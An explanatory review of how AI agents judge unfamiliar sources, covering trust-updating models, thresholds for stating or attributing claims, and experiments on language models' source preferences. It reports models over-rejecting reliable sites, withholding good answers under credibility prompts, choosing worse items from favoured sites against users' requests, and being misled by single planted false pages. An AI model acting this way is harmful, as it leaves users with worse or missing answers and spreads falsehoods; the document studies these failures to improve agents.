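Groups can do worse than individuals. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) simulated 285 groups whose members followed Olsson's model, and all of them split to some degree into opposing camps. Holding trust fixed slowed the split but didn't prevent it. In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) attributes the split to the combination of judging sources by whether their claims match expectations and allowing that some sources are biased. He doesn't think the method is irrational, because the simulated agents all follow the rules of probability. He also finds that discussions that divide a group often increase its members' overall knowledge, by his measure.

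Ignoring plausibility is risky too. Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi modelled people who filter information by who says it, and Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) reports that such filtering can also produce opposing groups.

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) may help to reconcile the two sides. In its simulations of 50-agent networks, agents that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first. When the evidence was right only 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the groups that adjusted their trust had settled on the wrong answer.

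An agent could reasonably use a claim's plausibility to answer the current question but leave it out of the score it stores for the source. In the example above, a new site's chance of being reliable falls from 50% to 17% because it is the first to report a surprising closure. If the agent stores that figure, it may skip the site's next story. It should instead record the claim as unchecked. If the council later confirms the closure, the site's chance of being reliable becomes 67%, up from 50% before the report.

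### The probability at which to state a claim

A probability of 75% doesn't tell an agent what to write. That also depends on what happens if the claim is wrong.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G the gain from stating it if it is true, and C the cost of stating it if it is false. Leaving it out counts as zero. Stating the claim is worth p × G − (1 − p) × C on average, which is more than zero when:

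p > C ÷ (C + G)

If a false statement does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Three independent reports of the library closure would give a probability of 75%, which is too low, but a fourth would raise it to 90%.

Nobody can measure C and G exactly, but rough values are often enough. If C is between two and eight times G, the threshold is between 67% and 89%, and many claims fall clearly outside that range.

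The agent can also attribute the claim to its source, which usually reduces both the harm of a false claim and the benefit of a true one. Suppose a plain statement gains 1 point if true and loses 4 if false, while an attributed one gains or loses half a point. Attribution is then the best option when the claim has between a 50% and an 87.5% chance of being true. Below that range, it is better to leave the claim out, and above it, to state the claim plainly. Without the option of attribution, the threshold for a plain statement would be 80%.

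The agent can use the same points to decide when to keep searching. If the claim is 75% likely to be true, attributing it is worth a quarter of a point on average. If the agent could find out for certain, it would state the claim when true and drop it when false, for an average of three-quarters of a point. A search that would settle the question is therefore worth up to half a point of time and expense. A search with only a one-in-five chance of settling it is worth up to a tenth of a point.

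An agent should decide separately whether to act on a claim, because acting has its own risks. Suppose a known retailer sells a camera for £840 and an unknown shop offers it for £800. If the shop is genuine, the user saves £40, and if it is fake, they lose £800. The agent should buy only if it is more than 95% sure that the shop is genuine (800 ÷ 840). If it is 85% sure, it might still mention the shop, explain its doubts, and leave the purchase to the user.

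### A medicine, a camera and a council

Suppose an unknown health site says a herbal sleeping remedy is safe to take with the blood thinner a user has been prescribed. Relying on the claim could cause serious bleeding if it is wrong, and only saves the user from looking for another remedy if it is right. If the harm is 200 times the benefit, the agent needs to be 99.5% confident in the claim before relying on it, and an unknown site's word alone will never justify that much confidence.

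Suppose the same site warns that the remedy and the blood thinner are dangerous together. If the warning is false, a user who follows it goes a few nights without the remedy, but if it is true, following it could prevent a hospital stay. If that benefit is 20 times as large as the harm from following a false warning, the warning is worth following when it has at least about a 5% chance of being true. The agent should therefore tell the user about the warning even if it thinks the warning is probably wrong, and suggest asking a pharmacist before taking the remedy. This low threshold doesn't apply if the site tells people to stop taking the blood thinner itself, because following a false claim could then be fatal.

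Agents should take care with shopping answers because people act on them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research in which people were more likely to buy after reading an AI summary of reviews than one written by a person. But the AI invented information in 60% of its answers about the products.

A mistake in local news may harm someone other than the user. If the three-month-old council site reports a library closure, a mistake might cause a wasted trip. If the site accuses a named councillor of taking bribes, repeating a false story could ruin that person's reputation, and attributing the story to the site would undo little of the damage.

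| What the agent can do | Medicine | Camera | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| State it | An interaction that the medicine's official leaflet confirms | The price it saw on the shop's page today | A vote recorded in the minutes |
| Attribute it | A warning about the remedy | The shop's promise of two-day delivery | The library closure, if only the site reports it |
| Search further | Check the leaflet and a health service's guidance | Check the maker's list of dealers | Look for the minutes |
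| Leave it out | An unsupported assurance that the remedy is safe | "Britain's most trusted camera shop" | The bribery accusation, unless documents support it |
| Refuse to act | Don't order the remedy | Don't pay or enter card details | Don't forward the accusation to a mailing list |

An agent will often do several of these at once. It could state the camera's price, attribute the delivery promise, and refuse to pay.

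### How readers respond to links and warnings

Attribution reduces harm only if the reader notices who made the claim, and a link is unlikely to make them notice. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, an experiment presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to the top search results for the answer, while others saw links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

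People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random. They trusted random links less than relevant ones, but they trusted five links no more than one. Participants moved the mouse over a link to see its address in only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%.

People who looked at the links trusted the answers less. When they looked at random links, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, so looking may not have caused the doubt. Still, for the 90% of answers whose links nobody looked at, a link to an unknown site probably affects trust about as much as a link to a national library.

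*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found the same effect in a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot who wanted a fact tended to trust the cited link whatever site it led to, and one said that opening it would take too long. An agent therefore has to state any doubt about the source in the same sentence as the claim, because few readers will discover it from the link. Chatbots often omit such doubts, as the September 2026 election audit found with partisan sites.

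According to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a credibility warning modestly lowers people's belief in disputed content and their willingness to share it. The size of the effect depends on the warning's wording and on whether people trust whoever gives it. But when only some items carry a warning, people believe the others more, even after someone explains how the labelling works.

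An agent that warns only about its worst source may make the rest look more credible than they are. It can avoid this by describing every source that matters to the answer in a few words, such as "the council's minutes" or "a site that opened in May".

General warnings about AI are probably a poor substitute for a warning about the particular source. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. The stronger labels made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Nobody in the experiment was warned about a particular source, so the result may not carry over completely.

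More specific signals seem to work better. When Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) added colour-coded highlighting to an AI search tool's answers, users caught more of its errors and made better decisions. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw search results beside an AI's text rated its invented content as less accurate than people who saw no results did. Both findings suggest putting any doubt, or the evidence for it, next to the claim it concerns.

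### Wording for a source the agent couldn't assess

"This source could not be assessed" is accurate but nearly useless, because it leaves out whether the agent looked, what it looked for, and how much the claim depends on the source. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) similarly criticizes labels such as "Highly Cited" in search results, which rarely come with an explanation of their origin or meaning.

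The user needs to know who is making the claim, where to confirm it, and what the agent tried to find out. Explaining this usually takes a sentence or two.

| Poor wording | Better wording | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "This site is unreliable." | "I found no rating or outside coverage of this site, so I can't tell how reliable it is." | Treats unknown as bad |
| "Reports say the library will close." | "One site, which opened in May, says the library will close. I couldn't find out who runs it." | Makes one source sound like several |
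| "Three sources confirm the closure." | "Three pages report the closure, but two of them copied the first." | Counts copies as confirmation |
| "There is no evidence that the well is contaminated." | "A residents' page says the well is contaminated. I found no test results either way." | Hides the only report |
| "Always verify important information." | "The shop isn't on the maker's list of dealers. Ask the maker before you pay." | Could follow any answer |

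An answer with a detailed caveat in every sentence would be long and tiring to read, so the agent should save detailed caveats for claims that would change what the user does. For a museum's opening hours, "according to the museum's website" is enough.

Agents should also avoid giving exact percentages when the inputs were guesses. "There is a 25% chance that the library will close" sounds like a measurement, but slightly more trust in the site would have made the figure 39%. "Probably not, though one new site says so" is closer to what the agent knows. If the user has to decide before the council publishes its minutes, the agent can add that the library's staff should know, and give their phone number.

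## How language models treat unfamiliar sources in experiments

Advice on judging unknown sources helps an agent only if its language model responds to evidence roughly as the advice assumes. Researchers test this by giving a model the same information under different source names. If the answer depends on the name, the model has a source preference, a tendency to favour information because of who supposedly provided it. In 2024 Wan and colleagues studied how the relevance and style of evidence affect models' answers, but they did not study the effect of who had published it.

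Preferring one source over another can be reasonable. If a land registry and an anonymous account disagree about who owns a house, and the agent can't check further, it should probably believe the registry. Such a preference does harm when it leads to misplaced trust or distrust.

### Invented sources with conflicting facts

Real outlets complicate these experiments because a model may remember things about them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of contradictory but equally plausible tables.

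They then attached an invented source to each table. It could be a government office in a fictional town, a newspaper with a name like "Herald", a person with a common first name and surname, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. None of these could have a track record. Thirteen open models, which anyone can download, had to choose between the two answers. To measure the effect of the sources, Schuster and colleagues calculated:

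preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 55% chance when neither table has a source. If that chance rises to 80% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for A that the model had without the sources. Each pair also appeared in both orders, because models often favour an answer because of its position.

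All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models usually ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals, and they ranked named people and social media users almost equally. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

The models also favoured popular sources, meaning newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Other details had only weak effects, with most models favouring local newspapers, people with academic titles, older people and women.

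Because the facts were fictional, neither answer was true, so the experiment can't show whether the models trusted or distrusted the wrong sources. Putting a registry first seems sensible for a date of birth, but the models saw only the registry's name, which anyone could invent. Llama 3.3 also relied on a name when it rated a real address, witneygazette.com, medium in credibility. It assumed the site belonged to a local newspaper, which Eldifrawi and colleagues say was wrong.

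The preference for popularity is harder to defend, since a large following is weak evidence about a date of birth.

Schuster and colleagues don't propose their order as a rule. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper Pravda about atomic submarines. An individual who knows the subject can deserve more trust than an institution, but their experiment gave models no information about expertise.

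### Choosing when nothing favours either answer

When neither table has a source, nothing in the prompt supports one answer over the other, so a careful model should decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models do this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 3%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59%.

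Naming the sources changed these figures only slightly for most models. Qwen2.5 32B's abstention rate fell to 46%, while the 14-billion-parameter version's rose from 46% to 56%. The order of preference among sources stayed the same for 11 models, so the order wasn't just a result of forcing them to choose.

So when an unknown source contradicts another page, a model may give a definite answer when it should say that the two disagree. The models in this experiment had to answer with a single letter or number and couldn't reason first, as agents normally can. Their low rate of abstaining is therefore better evidence of a model's first reaction than of what a full agent would write.

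### When the same claim appears twice

Schuster and colleagues then tried to overturn the models' strongest preference by repeating the weaker source's claim. They showed the models one table from a government office and two identical tables from one social media user. The second copy should have made no difference, but all the models switched to favouring the social media user's answer, with preferences moving by an average of 30 percentage points.

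Two further versions help explain why by showing that the models responded much more to seeing the text twice than to learning that a second person agreed. When the two identical tables came from different users, the shift was about 34 points, hardly more than when both came from the same user. When the same two users appeared together above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models kept favouring the government's answer.

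Trusting a claim more merely because it is repeated is a clear error, and people make it too. Psychologists call it the illusory truth effect, and a single repetition is enough to make people rate a statement as more accurate. An agent risks making this error when five unknown sites in its search results carry the same copied paragraph.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better, though the researchers tried it on only one small model. An agent's designers can avoid some of the problem by removing duplicate passages before the model reads them, while keeping a list of the sites that carried them.

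### Judging a source by its credentials

An agent that doesn't recognise a source may still find out how old it is or how many people follow it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models from six providers use such details. The team replaced the name of each news outlet or academic journal with a single credential, such as its number of followers, its age or its h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

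The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index. They were much less consistent about news outlets. Some favoured outlets with more followers and others those with fewer. Many also responded differently to an outlet's age in years than to its founding year, although both give the same information.

Models differ in how much weight they give an outlet's followers or age, and those differences may be defensible because the right weight isn't obvious. But a model has no good reason to change its answer when the same age is worded differently. An agent could reduce this problem by converting every credential to the same form before comparing sources.

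Khan and colleagues also found that a model may fail to recognise a known source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% with the account name @apfactcheck. The result comes from one small model and one outlet, and the outlet's web address didn't have the same effect. Still, a model could wrongly distrust an accurate post if it doesn't connect the account with the organisation. Khan and colleagues warn that a model could also wrongly trust an impostor whose account name resembles a trusted outlet's.

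Some of the models' preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in 19% when they were about computer vision.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing real unknown sources when they used sellers on Amazon, few of which a model could know by name. The models had to use each seller's price, delivery time, ratings and reviews, and they gave these different weights. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price.

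Telling models to ignore names worked less well. In a test with news stories about 3,855 events, an instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Developers may find it easier to tell an agent which evidence to use than which to disregard.

### Favoured sites in live search

In an ordinary search, two sites rarely offer the same item, so an agent that keeps choosing one site may be finding better items there. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, therefore compared items that met the same requirements. They gave 12 agents 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or academic papers, and let them search the web. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without being given its source.

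The researchers showed each list of results repeatedly, moving the items until each had appeared in every position. They then compared how often the agent selected each of two matching items when they were in the same position, and used these comparisons to calculate a score for each site. A score of +10 means the agent would select that site's items 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average site.

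In all three subjects, every agent favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, for example, and six avoided Expedia. The researchers then took pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two.

| Site with the worse item | Site with the better item | How often the worse item won |
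|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Disfavoured | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Favoured | 2% |

These are medians across the agents and subjects. Suppose a user wants a hotel with parking, breakfast and a pool, and the agent favours Booking.com and avoids Expedia. It finds a hotel with all three on Expedia and one without a pool on Booking.com. If it picks just one of them, it will usually pick the one without a pool, judging by the table.

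Avoiding a site had a larger effect than favouring one. Agents chose the worse item more often when a disfavoured site competed with a neutral one than when a neutral site competed with a favoured one. A site that agents avoid can therefore lose users even to neutral competitors.

The site's name caused part of the models' preference. Song and colleagues swapped the site names shown with two shopping items and changed nothing else. Models chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the favoured site's name, depending on the model. The differences were smaller for academic papers and places to stay.

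When an agent chooses a worse hotel because it favours the site listing it, this is close to misplaced distrust, since the agent passes over an option that better fits the request. The agent may sometimes have a good reason. A user might care about refunds or fake listings without mentioning them, and the sites that agents favoured also tended to meet stated requirements well.

The study provides less information about unfamiliar sites. Song and colleagues grouped together the sites that appeared too rarely to score individually, so the results mostly show how agents choose between names they know. A site can also count as neutral because there was too little evidence to detect a preference.

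### Filling a gap with a reputation

Search results often leave out something the user asked about. In the shopping test, agents sometimes filled this gap with a general belief about the shop. They chose a favoured site's product although its description gave no price, and explained that the site usually had low prices.

Song and colleagues tested this with five models and pairs of products that met the same requirements. Without further help, the models chose the favoured site's product 69% to 96% of the time. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both descriptions, all five models chose the favoured site's product less often. The rate fell by 28 percentage points for Tulu 3 8B but by 3 for Qwen3.5 27B, so a missing price explains some models' preferences much better than others'.

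Telling the models that a shop's address had no relation to the price had almost no effect on their preference, but telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction isn't much use for an unknown shop, because the agent doesn't know whether the shop is usually cheap.

It would be better for the agent to find a missing price by opening the product page, which takes one click. Otherwise, an agent that relies on reputations may skip an unknown shop because it has no reputation to make up for the missing price. Nobody has tested how often this happens.

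### An unattributed page with and without competition

Models treat a poor source very differently when they also have a better one. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of different sources. The least trustworthy were rambling, conspiratorial pages with no author or publisher. The researchers instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and, in the test with only one relevant document, to say "I don't know" if they lacked reliable information.

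The table shows how often the models failed on these unattributed pages. In the middle column, an article in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave a different answer from the page, and a model failed if it didn't give the article's answer. In the last column, the model wrote a summary from both documents and failed if it used the unattributed page.

| Model | Page alone | Against Britannica | In a summary |
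|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |

The last three models reason before they answer, and they were very good at choosing between two conflicting answers. But o3 included information from the unattributed page in 42% of its summaries. Writing a summary is closer to what an agent does than answering a single question, so the last column is probably the most relevant.

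The test allowed only an answer or "I don't know", so models couldn't attribute a claim to the page it came from. Their failures when shown a single page may therefore not reflect misplaced trust. The task would also give a perfect score to a model that rejected every unattributed page.

The synthetic documents also made the choice easier than it often is. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the conflict test with pairs of real news articles on the same event, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and added a small contradictory detail to each. The articles had similar styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, compared with an average of 9% on the synthetic documents, though many of its failures were abstentions.

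### One false page among true ones

In more recent tests, agents could search freely, but a single false page still misled them. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial webs with 77 sites and 15,476 articles about invented events. The agents could not know any of the sites, so they had to compare what the sites reported. Several articles supported each true answer, but the researchers placed one detailed false article at the top of the first search results.

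GPT-5 answered 65% of the questions correctly without the false article and 18% with it. The agents could open any number of true articles, but they rarely searched more when the evidence conflicted, and they stayed very confident when they were wrong.

The false article came first in the results, so part of the effect may come from trust in the search engine's ranking. *DRNOISE* (2026) didn't put the false document in a fixed position. In one of its 100 tasks, an agent had to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and had delivered three shipments on time. No single record stated the answer, so the agent had to combine certificate and delivery records. The researchers then added a short trade review that named the wrong supplier.

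Across the tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96% correct to 26% when the false document was available, and GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 fell to 1%. The agents tended to stop searching sooner after finding the direct answer. They sometimes repeated it even after retrieving records that disproved it.

This is strong evidence of misplaced trust, because each question had a correct answer and the agents could usually find it without the false page. They may have relied on that page more for its convenience than for its source, since a page that answers the question in one sentence saves the agent from combining several records. Telling the agents to verify their answers reduced the errors, but many remained. The software around the model also seems to matter, since GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points in another research system and by 66 in the main one.

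Both tests are harder than most searches, because no true page in *DRNOISE* states the answer directly, and Shah and Ozgur always put the false page first. On the real web, many false pages never reach the model. Even when Guerra and colleagues used an established site or submitted a new one to search engines, their invented pages appeared in only 42% of chatbot answers. Models often use unfamiliar pages that appear in search results, so the main obstacle for such a page may be getting into those results.

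### Recognising a better source without relying on it

A model can correctly describe a source's weaknesses and still use it. Ahdritz and Kleiman report a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that a document was fan fiction and needed confirmation from elsewhere. The model found no confirmation, but its final summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

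Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict what it will do. Khan and colleagues compared models' stated rankings of sources with their choices between identical stories, papers or products, and the match varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini's stated preference, for example, was for accounts with fewer followers, but its choices gave more weight to accounts with more. Schuster and colleagues made 195 similar comparisons. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way.

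Giving a model a description of each source might help it act on what it knows. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with 611 claims for which a Google search had returned both supporting and opposing pages. They gave three open models Media Bias/Fact Check's background information on the publishers. For publishers the site didn't cover, another program searched the web and wrote a description.

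Accuracy is misleading here because 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time. A fairer score weights true and false claims equally. On that score, background information raised each model's best result by about 1 to 2 points. Ge and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is small compared with the errors that remained.

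The descriptions worked best when the model read them alongside the evidence while answering. Removing less credible pages, or moving them down the list, often made the results worse. Credible sites may contain little about the claim, and the detail that helps settle it may be on a poor one. Automatic descriptions of unrated publishers had no clear benefit, probably because some were inaccurate. An agent that writes a background note on an unknown site should therefore include the evidence the note is based on, so that the model can check it.

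### When models reject good sources

Most of these experiments plant a false or worthless page and count how often the model uses it. Far fewer check whether a model ignores a good page, so there is less evidence on misplaced distrust. The best evidence comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which gave six models the homepages of 2,286 news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings.

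The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. But GPT-4o mini called 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Suppose an agent with Llama's 35% error rate on reliable sites checked 100 sites, 80 of them reliable, and identified 90% of the unreliable ones. It would reject 28 reliable sites and 18 unreliable ones, so most of the sites it rejected would be reliable.

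These mistakes affected reliable right-leaning sites most. When the models listed keywords to justify their ratings, they often gave "conspiracy", "misinformation" and the names of politicians such as Trump and Biden for unreliable sites, and terms such as "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models associate certain language with poor sources, and so mistake ordinary conservative journalism for extremist content.

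The researchers argue that the models imitate judgment by matching patterns of words. The keywords in the models' explanations are only indirect evidence for this, because an explanation may not describe how a model reached its rating. Better evidence comes from a test in which the models saw only a site's address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address and 0.86 from the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Much of their performance apparently came from what they already associated with a site's name. Using a known outlet's reputation is reasonable, but a new site has none, so the models might do considerably worse on it.

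Loru and colleagues also built an agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash that fetched pages and assessed them in steps. They asked 50 people without special training to follow the same procedure. On 27 Italian news sites, the agent identified all the unreliable ones but struggled to recognise the reliable ones, rejecting 77% of the sites that the participants considered reliable. The participants' ratings hardly matched NewsGuard's, so the agent may have been right to reject some of those sites.

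The agent usually put ownership transparency among its three most important criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, while people rarely chose it and paid more attention to the writing and tone. The agent's criteria seem better, but it could read only the homepage and up to two articles. A small site that names its owners on another page could fail on ownership transparency because the agent never saw that page.

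## Training better judgment of unknown sources

Developers can try to change how a model treats unfamiliar sources by rewriting its instructions, attaching a score to each document, or training the model. Rewriting an instruction takes minutes, while training may require thousands of examples. Researchers designed many of these methods for sources that somebody has already assessed, so a method that does well overall may not work as well on a site that opened last month.

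### Instructions in the prompt

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, includes the default system prompt for most of the models it tested. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which a model receives before the user's question. This one instructs models to prefer "reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation, and high-quality journalism", cross-check information, and note uncertainty when sources disagree. It gives no guidance on publishers with no reputation or claims that appear on only one page. The test's questions concern obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so the agents probably encountered many such pages.

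Giving models more specific instructions helps, but it is rarely enough. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition worked slightly better than mentioning only credibility. With either instruction, only the largest Llama model fully returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition.

Instructions about credibility can also make a model withhold more answers. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to check, with evidence from sources whose trust was labelled high, medium, low or unknown. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. They wanted the labels to affect a model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but not its verdict.

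When Su and colleagues put this rule in the prompt, the swap changed verdicts more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. For one model, it changed 20.0% of confident answers, up from 8.9%. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "not enough information". The prompt also advised models not to commit when they had only low-trust evidence, so they were partly following instructions. A developer who tells an agent to be careful with weak sources should therefore check how many good answers it stops giving.

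### Attaching scores to documents

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced credibility-aware generation, which labels each retrieved document as high or low in credibility and trains the model to use the labels when it answers. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Deng and colleagues presented a method that instead adjusts the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the text influences the next word, so that less credible documents have less influence.

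Both methods need an initial credibility score. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that Pan's team based its labels on reputation, which doesn't suit obscure sources. Deng's team relied on what the model already knew, although retrieval is meant to supply what the model doesn't know.

A simpler method reorders the search results without changing the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a fixed value for its type. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

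They tested this on 120 health documents and ten queries. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. "Relevant" meant that a document was on the right topic, so the result doesn't show that answers became more accurate. The collection also contained ten planted documents with false or misleading claims. Their share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, even though they had the low values assigned to users' posts or AI-generated text.

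The values Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose make it very hard for an unknown page to rank well. Even one that matches the query perfectly scores only 0.35, while a government page with a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.36. The program also ranks an unknown page below a user's post, although the page could be a government report.

In a further experiment, they adjusted the values after each query, using the correct answers as feedback. Values for source types that never reached the top five were not adjusted, so the value for unknown sources stayed at 0.35. A developer could avoid this by reserving one of the five places for a page from an unknown source.

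*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates each source's reliability score from user feedback. When a user confirms an answer, the program adds points to the sources that contributed to it, and when a user rejects an answer, it subtracts points. In simulations with six sources of differing reliability, this scoring improved performance by 10.7% over a conventional system.

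A newcomer's score can't change until the program uses that source. The program also adds up points instead of averaging them, which favours older sources. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, a source that was right in 800 of 1,000 answers has 600 points, while a newcomer that was right in all ten has 10. User feedback is another weakness, because someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell if the answer was correct.

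### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Hwang and colleagues' program, RA-RAG, estimates reliability without ratings or feedback. It first turns statements in the documents into short questions and collects each source's answers. It then works as follows:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The sources vote on each question, and the answer with the most weight behind it wins.
3. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that matched the winning ones.
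4. Each source gets a new weight, equal to the number of sources × its reliability − 1.
5. The program repeats the vote until the weights settle.

With five sources, a source that matches the winning answers 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, and one that matches 40% of the time gets 1. A source that matches 20% of the time gets 0, because it does no better than a random guess among five answers.

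Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on nine simulated sources. In the hardest case, seven were right 10% of the time and the other two 90%. A simple vote answered 33% of the questions correctly, while RA-RAG answered 56%, about as many as a program that was given each source's true reliability.

False sources were easier to detect in the simulation than they often are on the real web. Each picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so they rarely agreed. Seven real sites in a propaganda network may all repeat the same falsehood, and they would look accurate because they agree, like the copiers in Dong and colleagues' simulations. An agent should therefore group sites that share an origin before it counts votes.

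The method also gave reasonable estimates for real people. Hwang and colleagues used Google News to check claims by two politicians and posts by an account on X. They estimated reliabilities of 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% from human checks. The method classified about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the account's posts, because fewer sources had covered the recent news in those posts.

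To score a new source, RA-RAG needs many claims from it that other sources also cover. In the simulations, each source answered about 60% of 200 questions, or roughly 120. If a source is right 70% of the time, chance alone would typically put the estimate of its accuracy off by about 4 percentage points with 120 answers and 16 points with eight.

The formula also has no starting average, so a newcomer that answers one question and matches the winning answer gets a reliability of 100% and the largest possible weight. Adding the imaginary right and wrong claims from the Beta calculation would fix this. But an agent cannot cross-check the only catalogue of a county's wells, whatever formula it uses, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics often have too few references.

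### Fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning is further training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Schuster and colleagues used it to reduce the effect of repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of the model and trained another copy to minimise this loss, a number that measures its error:

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, trained without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, trained with repetition)

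D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge further. The first part preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when one table appears twice.

Suppose the original model gives the government's answer a 70% chance. If the trained copy gives it 40% when the rival table appears twice, the divergence is 0.18. The divergence falls to 0.02 if the copy gives it 60%, and to 0 if the copy gives it 70%.

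The training examples involved only newspapers and named people, while the test used government offices and social media users. When the model chose between a government table and a table with no source, repetition shifted its preference by 45.9 percentage points before training and 9.55 afterwards. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. These results all come from the small model Gemma 3 4B and depended on an instruction to consider credibility.

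The improvement on new source types is encouraging, since no training set can include every kind of site. This improvement would make it harder for a dishonest site to be believed by filling the search results with copies. But the loss doesn't depend on whether claims are true. It trains the model to imitate the original one, including any poor grounds for preferring a source.

Song and colleagues showed how training can accidentally teach models to prefer certain sources. They invented pairs of shops, attached them to real products, and trained three models to choose the product that better met a user's request. They then had the models choose between equally suitable products. The models chose a shop 70% to 75% of the time if it had offered the better product in 80% of the training examples, and 25% to 29% of the time if it had done so in 20% of them.

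Training on examples in which each shop had the better product half the time kept the models' choices close to 50% for each shop. It also reduced their existing preference for Amazon, which they had chosen over three competitors in 54% to 63% of equal comparisons before the training and in 50% to 52% afterward.

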